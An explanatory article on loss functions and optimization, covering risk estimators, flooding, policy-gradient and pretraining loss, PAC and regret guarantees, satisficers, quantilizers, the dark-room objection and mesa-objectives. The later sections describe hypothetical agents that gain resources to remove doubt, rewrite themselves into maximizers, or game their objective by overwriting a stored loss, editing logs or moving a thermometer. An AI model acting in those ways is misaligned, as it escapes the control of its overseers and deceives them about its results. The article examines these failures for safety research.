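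In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) observed this pattern in flexible networks, whose estimated loss fell below zero while their performance on new data got worse. They counted the estimate as zero whenever it went negative. During training, if the estimate for a batch of data falls too far below zero, the procedure takes a step to raise it. The corrected estimate is slightly too high on average, but they proved that this bias shrinks quickly as data accumulate. Lu and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to training on two unlabeled datasets with different shares of positive cases. Their corrections include taking the absolute value of a negative estimate.

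A negative estimate signals an error, but a positive estimate can also be wrong. If the true loss on healthy patients is 0.3, an estimate of 0.05 is much too low, but its sign doesn't reveal the error.

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020) applied a similar idea to ordinary training in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* Once a classifier labels all its training examples correctly, it can lower its log loss further by becoming more confident. Their method, *flooding*, stops this at a chosen level $b$ by replacing the training loss $J$ with $|J - b| + b$. With $b = 0.05$, a loss of 0.08 stays at 0.08, but a loss of 0.03 becomes 0.07, and the next step raises $J$ instead of lowering it. $J$ then hovers around 0.05, which doesn't mean that training has stalled.

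Ishida and colleagues found that flooding improved accuracy on new data in most of their benchmark tests. The entropy floor is one reason to expect this, since a training loss near zero on unpredictable data can only come from memorization. But they chose $b$ by comparing several values on held-out data rather than deriving it from the entropy.

Flooding controls only the average loss, and an average of 0.05 can consist of half the examples at 0 and half at 0.10. *iFlood* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022) therefore applies the flood level to each example separately. *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (Karakida, Takase and colleagues, 2023) offers a possible explanation for flooding's effect by connecting it to a penalty on steep slopes. A step down followed by an equal step up doesn't return the parameters exactly to where they started, because the slope has changed in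 between. The small net movement leads toward regions where the loss is flatter, which many researchers associate with better performance on new data.

### The "loss" in policy-gradient code

A *policy* is the rule a reinforcement learning system uses to choose its actions, and *policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy in the direction that should raise its reward. The simplest version uses the loss described earlier, which is the negative of the reward times the logarithm of the action's probability. Programs often print this loss during training, and readers can easily mistake it for a measure of progress.

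Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing. If the model chooses the rewarded action with probability $p$, its average reward is $p$ and its expected loss is $-p \ln p$.

| Chance of the rewarded action | Average reward | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.09 |

As the model improves from 1% to 50%, the loss rises sevenfold. Many programs first subtract the average reward from each reward, which makes training steadier, but the loss still doesn't measure progress. With this change, the expected loss is −0.20 at 90% and −0.05 at 99%, so it rises as the model improves.

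*Spinning Up in Deep RL* (2018), OpenAI's tutorial on reinforcement learning, explains how the policy gradient loss differs from an ordinary loss. Engineers usually compute a loss on data that don't depend on the model's parameters, but here the current policy produces the data, so the data change at every step. The loss also doesn't approximate the average reward. It is useful only because its slope points in the right direction on average, at the current parameters and with data from the current policy.

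Even that property holds only for the next step. Suppose a batch contains only one kind of action, with a reward of −1. The loss is then the logarithm of that action's probability, and a program that kept minimizing it on the same batch would push the probability toward zero and the loss toward minus infinity. If the only alternative has a reward of −5, the average reward would fall toward −5 while the loss kept improving. The tutorial recommends ignoring the loss and watching the average *return*, the total reward the system collects in an episode.

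### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

A series of losses is much easier to interpret when every model predicts the same held-out text. In November 2026, OpenAI published such a series for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The figures are for *base models*, which have been through *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text.

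*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the post that accompanied the data, describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. An efficient code uses about −log₂ $p$ bits for a result to which the forecaster gave probability $p$, so a lower log loss means a shorter file. A forecaster who knows the biased coin's true probability can record 1,000 tosses in about 469 bits, while one who believes it is 80% needs about 522.

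overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In terms of probabilities, the geometric mean of what the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where this figure would be about 50%.

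Most of the fall in loss came late. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organization METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the data, excluding an internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. With so few models, the ratio depends on the fitting method. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

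Several features of the measurement could have distorted the curve. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. That tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to split text into fewer tokens, which would raise the loss per token and hide some of the progress after GPT-4. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. One critique is that recent models train on more code and so have an advantage on a test made of code.

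Some evidence counts against that critique. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the losses of models with downloadable weights on code, web text and miscellaneous writing, all published after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses correlated strongly. This makes it less likely that the choice of code created OpenAI's curve, but it doesn't rule that out for models Ivanov could not test.

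A real fall also may not be the start of a lasting trend. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The kink coincides with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research.

Anthropic, a rival AI company, published its own loss curve on December 4. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was fairly flat. That difference supports gw's explanation of much of OpenAI's kink as recovery from a stall, but recovery can't be the whole explanation if Anthropic's loss also began falling faster. Comparing the heights of the curves doesn't help, because each company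 used its own data and units.

### From prediction to capability

If the measurements are sound, OpenAI's newer base models are much better at predicting OpenAI's code. It is harder to tell from the loss how much more they can do, because the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy. Suppose one token in 1,000 requires a difficult inference, and a new model raises the probability of the right answer there from 1% to 90%. The average loss falls by only 0.0045. Slightly better guesses about spacing everywhere could lower it by the same amount. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss values.

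As with the surrogate losses, a lower value does not guarantee fewer mistakes. Suppose one model gives the correct answer a probability of 51% on each of ten yes-or-no questions. It gets all ten right, with an average loss of 0.67. Another model gives the correct answer 99% on eight questions and 40% on two. It gets two wrong, but its average loss is only 0.19. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that perplexity can be unsuitable for choosing between models.

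The larger gap between loss and capability comes from what happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the post in which Anthropic released its curve, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and act as an assistant. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the comparison Kaplan drew, using OpenAI's losses and Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests:

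| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length, and they score far above GPT-4o at almost the same loss. Between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, which did not have that training, the model with the lower loss has the higher score. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one.

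Ivanov estimated this effect from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, after adjusting their losses for tokenizers. At a fixed loss, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models. About half of the progress (95% interval 35% to 75%) would therefore have continued without any improvement in pretraining loss. The estimate may not apply to closed models, or to a future in which companies can advance only through training after pretraining.

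This matters for the proposal in Pachocki's post that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. A company might also raise a model's measured loss without making the model less capable. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never produces the letter Z, which could be arbitrarily capable even though its loss is infinite on any text containing that letter.

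The acceleration of 2026 shows the same gap in the other direction. According to Techkoll, neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index has a trend break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. In a research note of December 5, METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how effectively they use long outputs, such as written reasoning, and that the share of OpenAI's models' capability that comes from this skill rather than pretraining has varied over time. This hypothesis fits the table above, where o3 gained 22 points over GPT-4o with almost no change in loss.

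A falling loss is also weak evidence about a model's goals. OpenAI obtained these figures by giving finished base models a text and recording the probabilities they assigned to each token. A system could reach 0.76 with no goals, with accurate prediction as its goal, or by predicting well as a means to something else. The figures for o1 and o3 also describe the models before reinforcement learning shaped how they act, so the pretraining loss would not reflect any goals they acquired at that stage.

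## When a small loss is enough

A language model cannot reach zero loss on text that is partly unpredictable, and nobody knows how close to zero it could get. A useful guarantee about a loss therefore compares it with something achievable, such as the loss of the best rule in a known set, and allows a tolerance. The tolerance also affects whether an agent that minimizes a loss will ever stop working on it, since a minimum possible loss of zero is not enough to make the agent stop.

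### Close to the best rule

A hospital has 1,000 candidate rules for diagnosing an infection and must choose one by testing them on the records of past patients. The loss is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one. The hospital sets a tolerance $\epsilon$ of 0.05 and a failure probability $\delta$ of 0.01. It wants a procedure that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, returns a rule whose expected loss is at most $\epsilon$ above that of the best candidate. If the best candidate is wrong for 12% of patients, such a procedure has at least a 99% chance of returning a rule that is wrong for no more than 17%.

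Learning theorists call this guarantee *agnostic PAC learning* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). *Exploiting Smoothness in Statistical Learning, Sequential Prediction, and Stochastic Optimization* (2014) defines it for any non-negative loss and requires the procedure to work for every distribution of the data. Original PAC learning assumed that some candidate has zero loss, as *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) explains, and the agnostic version drops that assumption. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) uses the agnostic version to choose stand-ins for assembly members who may drop out. There may be no set of stand-ins with zero loss for every pattern of dropouts, so the method tries to come close to the best available set.

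The simplest procedure is to pick the rule with the fewest mistakes on the records. With $n$ records, the chance that a given rule's recorded error rate is more than $\epsilon/2$ away from its true error rate is at most $2e^{-n\epsilon^2/2}$. The chance that this happens to any of the 1,000 rules is at most 1,000 times as large. If it happens to none of them, the chosen rule's true error rate is at most $\epsilon/2$ above its recorded rate. That recorded rate is no higher than the best rule's, which is at most $\epsilon/2$ above the best rule's true rate. The chosen rule is therefore within $\epsilon$ of the best. Setting the failure probability to $\delta$ gives

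$$n = \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2{,}000}{\delta},$$

or 9,765 records. If the hospital knew in advance that one of the rules was never wrong, 231 records would be enough. Halving the tolerance would double that smaller number but quadruple the larger one.

The number of rules matters much less, because it appears inside a logarithm. A million rules would require about 15,300 records. Any finite set of rules is learnable in this sense, according to *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), which also notes that the definition ignores computing time. For infinite sets, the *VC dimension* replaces the number of rules. It is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) gives a procedure for yes-or-no classification whose guarantee no other procedure can improve on by more than a constant factor, whatever the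 best rule's error rate.

The guarantee does not make the loss small in absolute terms. If the best of the hospital's rules is wrong for 40% of patients, a rule that is wrong for 45% meets the guarantee. The calculation also assumes that future patients come from the same population as the records, so the guarantee does not apply if a new strain of the infection arrives.

### Close to the best adviser

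A different guarantee holds without any assumption about where the data come from. Suppose that each morning 10 advisers each make a forecast, a learner combines their forecasts into one, and the day's events then give each adviser a loss between 0 and 1. The learner's total regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the single adviser who turns out to have done best over the whole period. This differs from the regret of a single decision, which compares an action with the best one in the state that held.

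*MetaCURL* (2024) sets out the standard method, called Hedge or the exponentially weighted average forecaster. *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (2022) traces it to Vovk in 1990 and to Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994. The learner starts by giving every adviser the same weight. After each round, it multiplies each adviser's weight by $e^{-\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is that adviser's loss and $\eta$ is a learning rate. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Its next forecast is the weighted average of the advisers' forecasts. If the loss function is convex, the learner's loss is no higher than the weighted average of the advisers' losses.

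The guarantee follows from keeping track of the total weight without rescaling. If each of $N$ advisers starts with a weight of 1, the total after $n$ rounds is at least $e^{-\eta L^*}$, the weight of the best adviser alone, whose total loss is $L^*$. Each round also multiplies the total by at most $e^{-\eta \hat\ell + \eta^2/8}$, where $\hat\ell$ is the weighted average loss in that round. If those averages add up to $\hat L$, the total is at most $N e^{-\eta \hat L + n\eta^2/8}$. Combining the two limits gives

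$$\hat L - L^* \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{n\eta}{8}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln N/n}$, where it equals $\sqrt{(n/2)\ln N}$. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates this result from a 2006 textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi.

With 10 advisers and 10,000 rounds, $\eta$ is about 0.043, so a loss of 1 cuts an adviser's weight by about 4%. Each of the two terms is about 53.6, so total regret is at most about 107, or 0.011 per round. Over a million rounds, the limit on total regret is about 1,073, which is ten times as high but only 0.001 per round. Because the total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret approaches zero.

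This choice of $\eta$ requires knowing the number of rounds in advance. A learner who doesn't know it can lower the learning rate as the rounds go by. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) proves a limit of $\sqrt{n\ln N}$ for this version, or about 152 in the example, compared with about 215 from the textbook's theorem.

The limit on regret holds even if an opponent picks the outcomes to make the learner do badly, but regret only compares the learner with the best single adviser. Suppose one adviser is right only in odd rounds and another only in even rounds, so each is wrong 5,000 times in 10,000 rounds. A learner who is also wrong 5,000 times has zero regret, although switching between the advisers each round would have avoided every error.

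### Why a floor does not stop an optimizer

Neither guarantee requires the lowest possible loss. The hospital can stop collecting records at 9,765, because the tolerance defines when a result is good enough. A floor at zero would not necessarily have the same effect on an agent that acts to minimize a loss, even though the loss cannot go below zero.

An agent might have a loss of 0 if it has made at least 100 items and 1 otherwise. It counts 100 items, but there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it has miscounted and made too few, so its expected loss is 0.0001. A further check would find 90% of such errors, and the agent would then make the missing items.

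| Further checks | Expected loss | Reduction from one more check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.000009 |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 0.0000009 |
| 3 | 0.0000001 | 0.00000009 |

An agent tasked with making at least 100 items can never be certain that it has made enough, so its expected loss never reaches zero and another check always lowers it. If checking adds nothing to the loss, an agent that minimizes expected loss will never stop. It could also make spare items or build better instruments for counting. Changing the loss to require exactly 100 items would remove the reason to make spares, but the agent would still keep counting.

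A powerful agent with a limited goal might still use enormous resources to remove a tiny doubt about whether it has met that goal. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, described an agent with a bounded utility function that would "obsessively count" its paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument well known in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, gives Bostrom's example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, the agent always values becoming more certain over doing nothing.

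A small penalty for each check does stop the agent. If each check adds 0.000001 to the loss, the first two checks are worth making and the third is not. A tolerance can also stop it. An agent told to halt as soon as its expected loss is below 0.001 halts after the first count. Adding 5 to every loss raises the floor from 0 to 5 but changes none of the reductions in the table, so an agent with a penalty for each check still stops after two. An agent with a tolerance also halts at the same point if its threshold is raised by 5. If the threshold stays at 0.001, its expected loss never falls below it and the agent never halts.

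Even if the agent's count could not be wrong, the loss would give it no reason to prefer halting, because its expected loss would be exactly zero whether it halted or kept working.

The penalty has to cover whatever people want to limit. An agent penalized for checks but not for spare items has a reason to fill a warehouse with spares. A deadline also helps. If the loss depends only on how many items exist at five o'clock today, nothing the agent does afterward can lower it, but the agent still has a reason to use every available machine until five.

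### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon studied people who stop at "good enough" and called this behavior *satisficing*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* defines it as considering options until one meets a preset threshold, the *aspiration level*. If the threshold is fixed, the acceptable options are those within some $\epsilon$ of the best, much like the hospital's acceptable rules.

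In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon describes someone selling a house who regards any price of at least $15,000 as satisfactory. The payoff is 1 for a satisfactory price and 0 for any other. Simon points out that the simple function Wald used in statistics, which counts only whether a decision is wrong, is a payoff of the same kind. Such payoffs make searching much easier. In two chess positions, Simon estimated that there were about $10^{24}$ legal ways to play the next sixteen moves, but that a player looking for a clearly winning line instead of the best one needed to examine fewer than 100.

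One objection is that a rational seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000. Simon replies that the seller may never have both offers at once. If offers arrive one at a time, the seller must accept or reject each before seeing the next, and so needs a threshold anyway.

The best threshold is the average price the seller can expect after rejecting today's offer. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and the seller must accept the last day's offer. The expected price on the last day is $15,000, so that is the threshold for the second-to-last day. A seller who reaches the second-to-last day and uses that threshold can expect $16,000, so that is the threshold for the third-to-last day.

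Someone who calculates thresholds this way is still maximizing, and many economists describe satisficing as maximization that accounts for the cost of searching. Simon answered that real sellers don't know the probabilities and instead start with a high threshold, which they adjust as offers come in. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of more than 60 years of research, reports that satisficing usually does worse than optimizing when the probabilities are known.

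Armstrong considers whether satisficing would make an AI system safer. An agent that aims for an expected 9 paperclips can stop once it is 90% sure it has made 10. It has no reason to keep counting them, because the threshold applies to the expected utility of its action, not to the outcome. The drawback is that very different actions can pass the threshold. A gamble with a one in a million chance of 10 million paperclips, and otherwise none, passes because its expected value is 10.

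Armstrong's main objection is that turning into a maximizer may be one of the acceptable actions. A maximizer does at least as well as a satisficer by the satisficer's own measure, so if the agent can rewrite itself, becoming a maximizer may be the easiest way to meet the target. A commenter gives an example in which it is the only way. A game show contestant wants an expected 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down for 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected prize before the toss is 8.5, which is below her target. If she becomes a maximizer before the toss, her expected prize is 9.

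One commenter replies that she does not need to become a maximizer, only to decide before the toss to turn down the first prize. If her target were 8, she could stay as she is. Another commenter proposes putting the threshold inside the utility function, so that anything above 9 paperclips counts the same. Armstrong answers that such an agent is a maximizer with a bounded utility function. If its threshold applies to the number of paperclips actually made, it will also keep counting.

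The title of Armstrong's post overstates its conclusion. The argument shows that satisficing permits an agent to become a maximizer and occasionally requires it to act like one, but not that satisficers generally will. This is still a safety problem, because the definition of satisficing doesn't determine which acceptable action the agent takes. Simon's seller takes the first acceptable offer, and the market determines which one comes first. If a machine generates its own options, the outcome depends on the order in which it considers them.

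*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies the idea to language models. Its method maximizes one objective when the model produces an answer, while keeping the others above set thresholds, and requires no retraining. The paper leaves open whether this reduces the harm from over-optimizing an imperfect reward. Since the method still maximizes the primary objective, it can still exploit any flaw in that objective that the thresholds don't cover.

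### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that does specify how to choose among good options. It needs a *base distribution*, which assigns each action a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it. A *quantilizer* ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the base distribution, and picks one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. With $q = 0.1$, it picks from the top 10%. With $q = 1$, it samples from the whole base distribution, and as $q$ approaches zero it approaches a maximizer.

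No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If actions also do some amount of harm, zero or more, that the utility function leaves out, the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution. For example, one action in a million might crash the stock market, doing 1 million units of harm, and also have the highest expected utility under the function the designer wrote.

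| Method | Chance of a crash | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Maximizer | certain | 1,000,000 |

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, discusses the objection that a satisficer might build a maximizer. It replies that building a maximizer may be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If people would almost never hand their decisions to a maximizer, a quantilizer based on their behavior will rarely do so either.

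This makes the base distribution the weak point. If ordinary actions are already dangerous, limiting the danger to 10 or 100 times that level doesn't make the quantilizer safe. The same limit applies to useful actions, so a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10 million chance of finding a cure that people would find one time in a billion.

MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. When an agent quantilizes each step separately, the limits multiply. With $q = 0.1$ and ten steps, a harmful sequence can become up to 10 billion times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Quantilizing over complete plans keeps the limit at 10, but requires a base distribution over those plans.

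*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines the assumption that hidden costs are never negative. If actions can also have hidden benefits, the guarantee is weaker but still holds, provided those benefits have an upper limit. Without such a limit, copying the base distribution or maximizing offers a better guarantee. The assumption is useful because it prevents hidden benefits in the base distribution from masking hidden harms. Suppose half of the base actions have a hidden cost of 1 million and the other half a hidden benefit of 1 million. The average hidden cost is zero, but if the harmful half ranks higher, a 0.5-quantilizer always picks a harmful action.

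Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the real aim was to keep going and cover distance. The system that maximized this reward leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate the human demonstrations that earned the most faulty reward. They did better on the real aim than the maximizers in all three tasks.

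Quantilizers did less well against plain imitation of all the demonstrations. A 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on a car-driving task and a pinball game. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee. The experiments therefore support quantilizing over maximizing a faulty reward, but they don't show that quantilizing reliably improves on imitation.

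Carey's networks only approximated true quantilizers. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought, someone who helped write a proposal for risk-averse AI says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. The same limit is easier to impose when a program chooses an action. The program can draw 100 actions from the base distribution and take the one with the highest expected utility. Because it can only take an action it has drawn, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

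### The dark room

The counting agent never reaches its floor. The opposite worry is that an agent could reach its floor too easily, by doing nothing useful. This problem arises for the *free energy principle*, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, according to which organisms act so as to keep their surprise low. Surprise here is minus the logarithm of the probability of what the organism senses, so it has the same form as log loss. (Free energy is a quantity that is never below surprise and is easier to calculate.)

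One objection to the theory that organisms only minimize surprise is that they would then find a dark, silent room and stay there, because such a room is perfectly predictable. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of a book on the theory, quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes that "There's more to life than that" in a recent version of this objection.

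Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark answered in 2012 that surprise is always relative to what the organism expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* restates the answer by distinguishing the entropy of what the organism senses, which is lowest in the dark room, from the organism's average surprise under its own model of the world, which need not be lowest there. Natural selection can build expectations into that model, such as not being dehydrated, and experience can add others.

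For example, an animal might be in a garden with four equally common sights or in a room that is always dark. The entropy of what it sees is 2 bits in the garden and zero in the room. But if its model gives darkness a probability of 1% and each garden sight 24.75%, its average surprise is 2.01 bits in the garden and 6.64 bits in the room, so it keeps its surprise lower by staying in the garden. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat, unlike a human, might expect to spend long periods in the dark.

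This answers the question about the dark room, but it invites the objection that it puts the animal's preferences into its expectations. For any utility function $u$ on a finite list of outcomes, we can give each outcome a probability proportional to $e^{u}$. The surprise of an outcome is then $-u$ plus a constant, so minimizing expected surprise is the same as maximizing expected utility. If being fed has a utility of 3 and being hungry has a utility of 0, the model gives being fed a probability of 95%. The surprises are 0.05 and 3.05 nats, which differ by 3, as the utilities do. Since any such preferences can be written this way, saying that an organism minimizes surprise does not rule any of them out.

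Supporters can reply that the expectations are not arbitrary, because they have to fit the organism's body and history. Friston and colleagues wrote that the principle needs careful unpacking "in each sphere of its application". Someone who works out in advance what a species expects can make predictions that could fail. But those predictions come from the particular expectations, and the principle of minimizing surprise adds little until someone has specified them.

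Evidence also changes ordinary expectations without necessarily changing preferences. After a month in a dark cell, a prisoner may correctly give darkness a 99% chance the next morning. The surprise at finding darkness is then only about 0.01 bits, yet the prisoner still wants to leave. To explain this, the theory needs a second set of probabilities that stays fixed however much darkness the prisoner sees. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* calls these "prior preferences" and notes that including them changes the minimum of free energy.

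## What it means to say that a system wants low loss

A *decision-maker's loss* guides choices as the decision-maker makes them. The agent that kept recounting its 100 items used one when it compared expected losses before every action, and so does a doctor who consults a table of losses. If someone changes the table so that side effects count for more, the doctor's next decision may change.

A loss function shapes a model's parameters during training, but the finished model runs without it and need not contain its formula or keep track of its value.

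In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model writes several responses, and a program returns the one that a separate reward model scores highest. Replacing the reward model immediately changes which responses users see. The score therefore guides the whole system's choices, even if the language model inside it doesn't represent any such score.

### Four uses of the word "loss"

The AI researcher Alex Turner distinguishes four things people mean by "loss function". A reader can tell which one is meant by checking what computes the number, where and when it does so, and for which inputs the number is defined.

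| Use | Example | What computes it, and when | Inputs it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical loss | "The loss updated the network" | The training program, at each step | The examples in that run |
| Mathematical loss | "The loss is convex" | Nothing has to, because it is a definition | Everything in its domain |
| A loss that matches a goal | "This loss captures good writing" | Unclear until the speaker explains | Unclear |
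| A loss the system cares about | "The model wants low loss" | The model, if anything does, while it runs | Whatever the model can represent |

Turner would keep the first two uses, drop the third, and allow the fourth only if the speaker specifies the preference.

The third use causes trouble when someone claims that a loss is perfectly aligned with writing good novels. This might mean that a system can get a low loss only by writing a good novel, that only good novels minimize the function in an idealized version of the problem, or that training on the loss will produce a good novelist. A loss based on the scores of a panel of perfect critics would satisfy the second reading. It would not satisfy the first, because a program that overwrote the critics' scores would get a low loss without writing anything. It could also fail the third, because a model whose drafts were all equally bad would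 get the same score for each of them and learn nothing.

Some researchers still find the third use useful for distinguishing two kinds of failure. Either the reward went to behavior the designer didn't want, or it went to the right behavior but the system learned to do it for the wrong reasons. Better scoring could fix the first failure but probably not the second. Turner replies that one can describe the first failure by listing the situations in which bad behavior earned reward, which carries the same information without suggesting that the reward contains a goal.

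The fourth use covers the claim that "the model wants to minimize its loss". Suppose a system forecasts the reading of an outdoor thermometer and can also act on the world. It has three ways to lower the loss stored in the computer's memory:

| Action | Stored loss is low | Forecast matches the thermometer | Forecast matches the weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study the clouds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Put the thermometer in a refrigerator | Yes | Yes | No |
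| Overwrite the stored loss with zero | Yes | No | No |

A system that wanted a low number in memory could take any of these actions, and overwriting the number might be the easiest. A system that wanted to predict the thermometer might put it in the refrigerator, which is a small version of the dark room. Only a system that wanted to predict the weather would have to study the clouds.

Even "the stored number" can refer to several things. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), an essay on how training might shape what AI systems pursue, considers a system that wants a high reward in the log files. If the system edits the logs but not the reward that the training program uses, training will not strengthen the tendency that led to the edit.

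Computers usually don't calculate a loss when a model is in ordinary use. When someone asks a chatbot for advice, for example, no program compares the reply with a correct answer. A chatbot that wanted low loss would therefore need to want something else in that conversation, such as giving the reply that would have had a low loss in training.

### Two policies with the same training loss

Suppose a system trains on mazes where the exit is always a red door. Its loss is 0 if it reaches the exit and 1 if it doesn't. Training might produce a policy that heads for doors or a policy that heads for red things. Either would have a training loss of 0. In a new maze with a blue door and a red ball, the first policy goes to the door and the second goes to the ball.

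The training loss cannot distinguish them. If $f$ is a policy, $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the training inputs, $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are the right answers and $\ell$ is the loss on one example, then

$$L(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

A policy's behavior affects its training loss only on the training inputs. Two policies that behave the same on those inputs have the same training loss, however much they differ elsewhere. Similarly, in curve fitting, the functions $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = x^2$ both pass through the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), so both have zero squared error on those points, but at $x = 3$ they predict 3 and 9.

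One can still apply squared error at $x = 3$ once someone supplies the true value, just as the maze's designer can say that the blue door was the right answer. But "1 unless the system reaches the exit" and "1 unless the system reaches something red" give identical losses in every training maze, so the training run contains no evidence for one over the other. A utility function over outcomes in the new maze would have to rank the door above the ball, rank the ball above the door, or rank them equally.

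Other features of training, including the model's starting parameters, determine which policy emerges. The post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* considers two ways of completing a task that earn the same reward, such as writing code while feeling happy and while feeling distressed. Reinforcement learning can amplify the model's initial tendency toward one of them.

For example, suppose a model fails at a task 50% of the time, succeeds with one method 40% of the time, and succeeds with a second method 10% of the time. Either success earns a reward of 1. In the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, with one adjustable score for each option, training reinforces each method in proportion to how often the model uses it. By the time the model succeeds 99% of the time, it uses the first method about 96% of the time and the second about 3%. The model used the first method 4 times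 as often as the second before training and now uses it about 30 times as often, even though both earned the same reward.

### Trained-for and learned objectives

The maze example comes from Vladimir Mikulik. In 2019, he, Evan Hubinger and other colleagues named the two objectives in it. The *base objective* is what the training process optimizes, which here is reaching the exit. The *mesa-objective* is what the trained system pursues, if it pursues anything.

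A network trained for low loss might have no aims. Engineers have optimized the shape of bottle caps to keep liquid in, but a bottle cap doesn't pursue anything. Natural selection favored people who reproduced, and people do have aims, but reproduction as such is rarely the main one. If it were, far more people would donate sperm and eggs. A trained network could resemble the bottle cap, the person, or neither.

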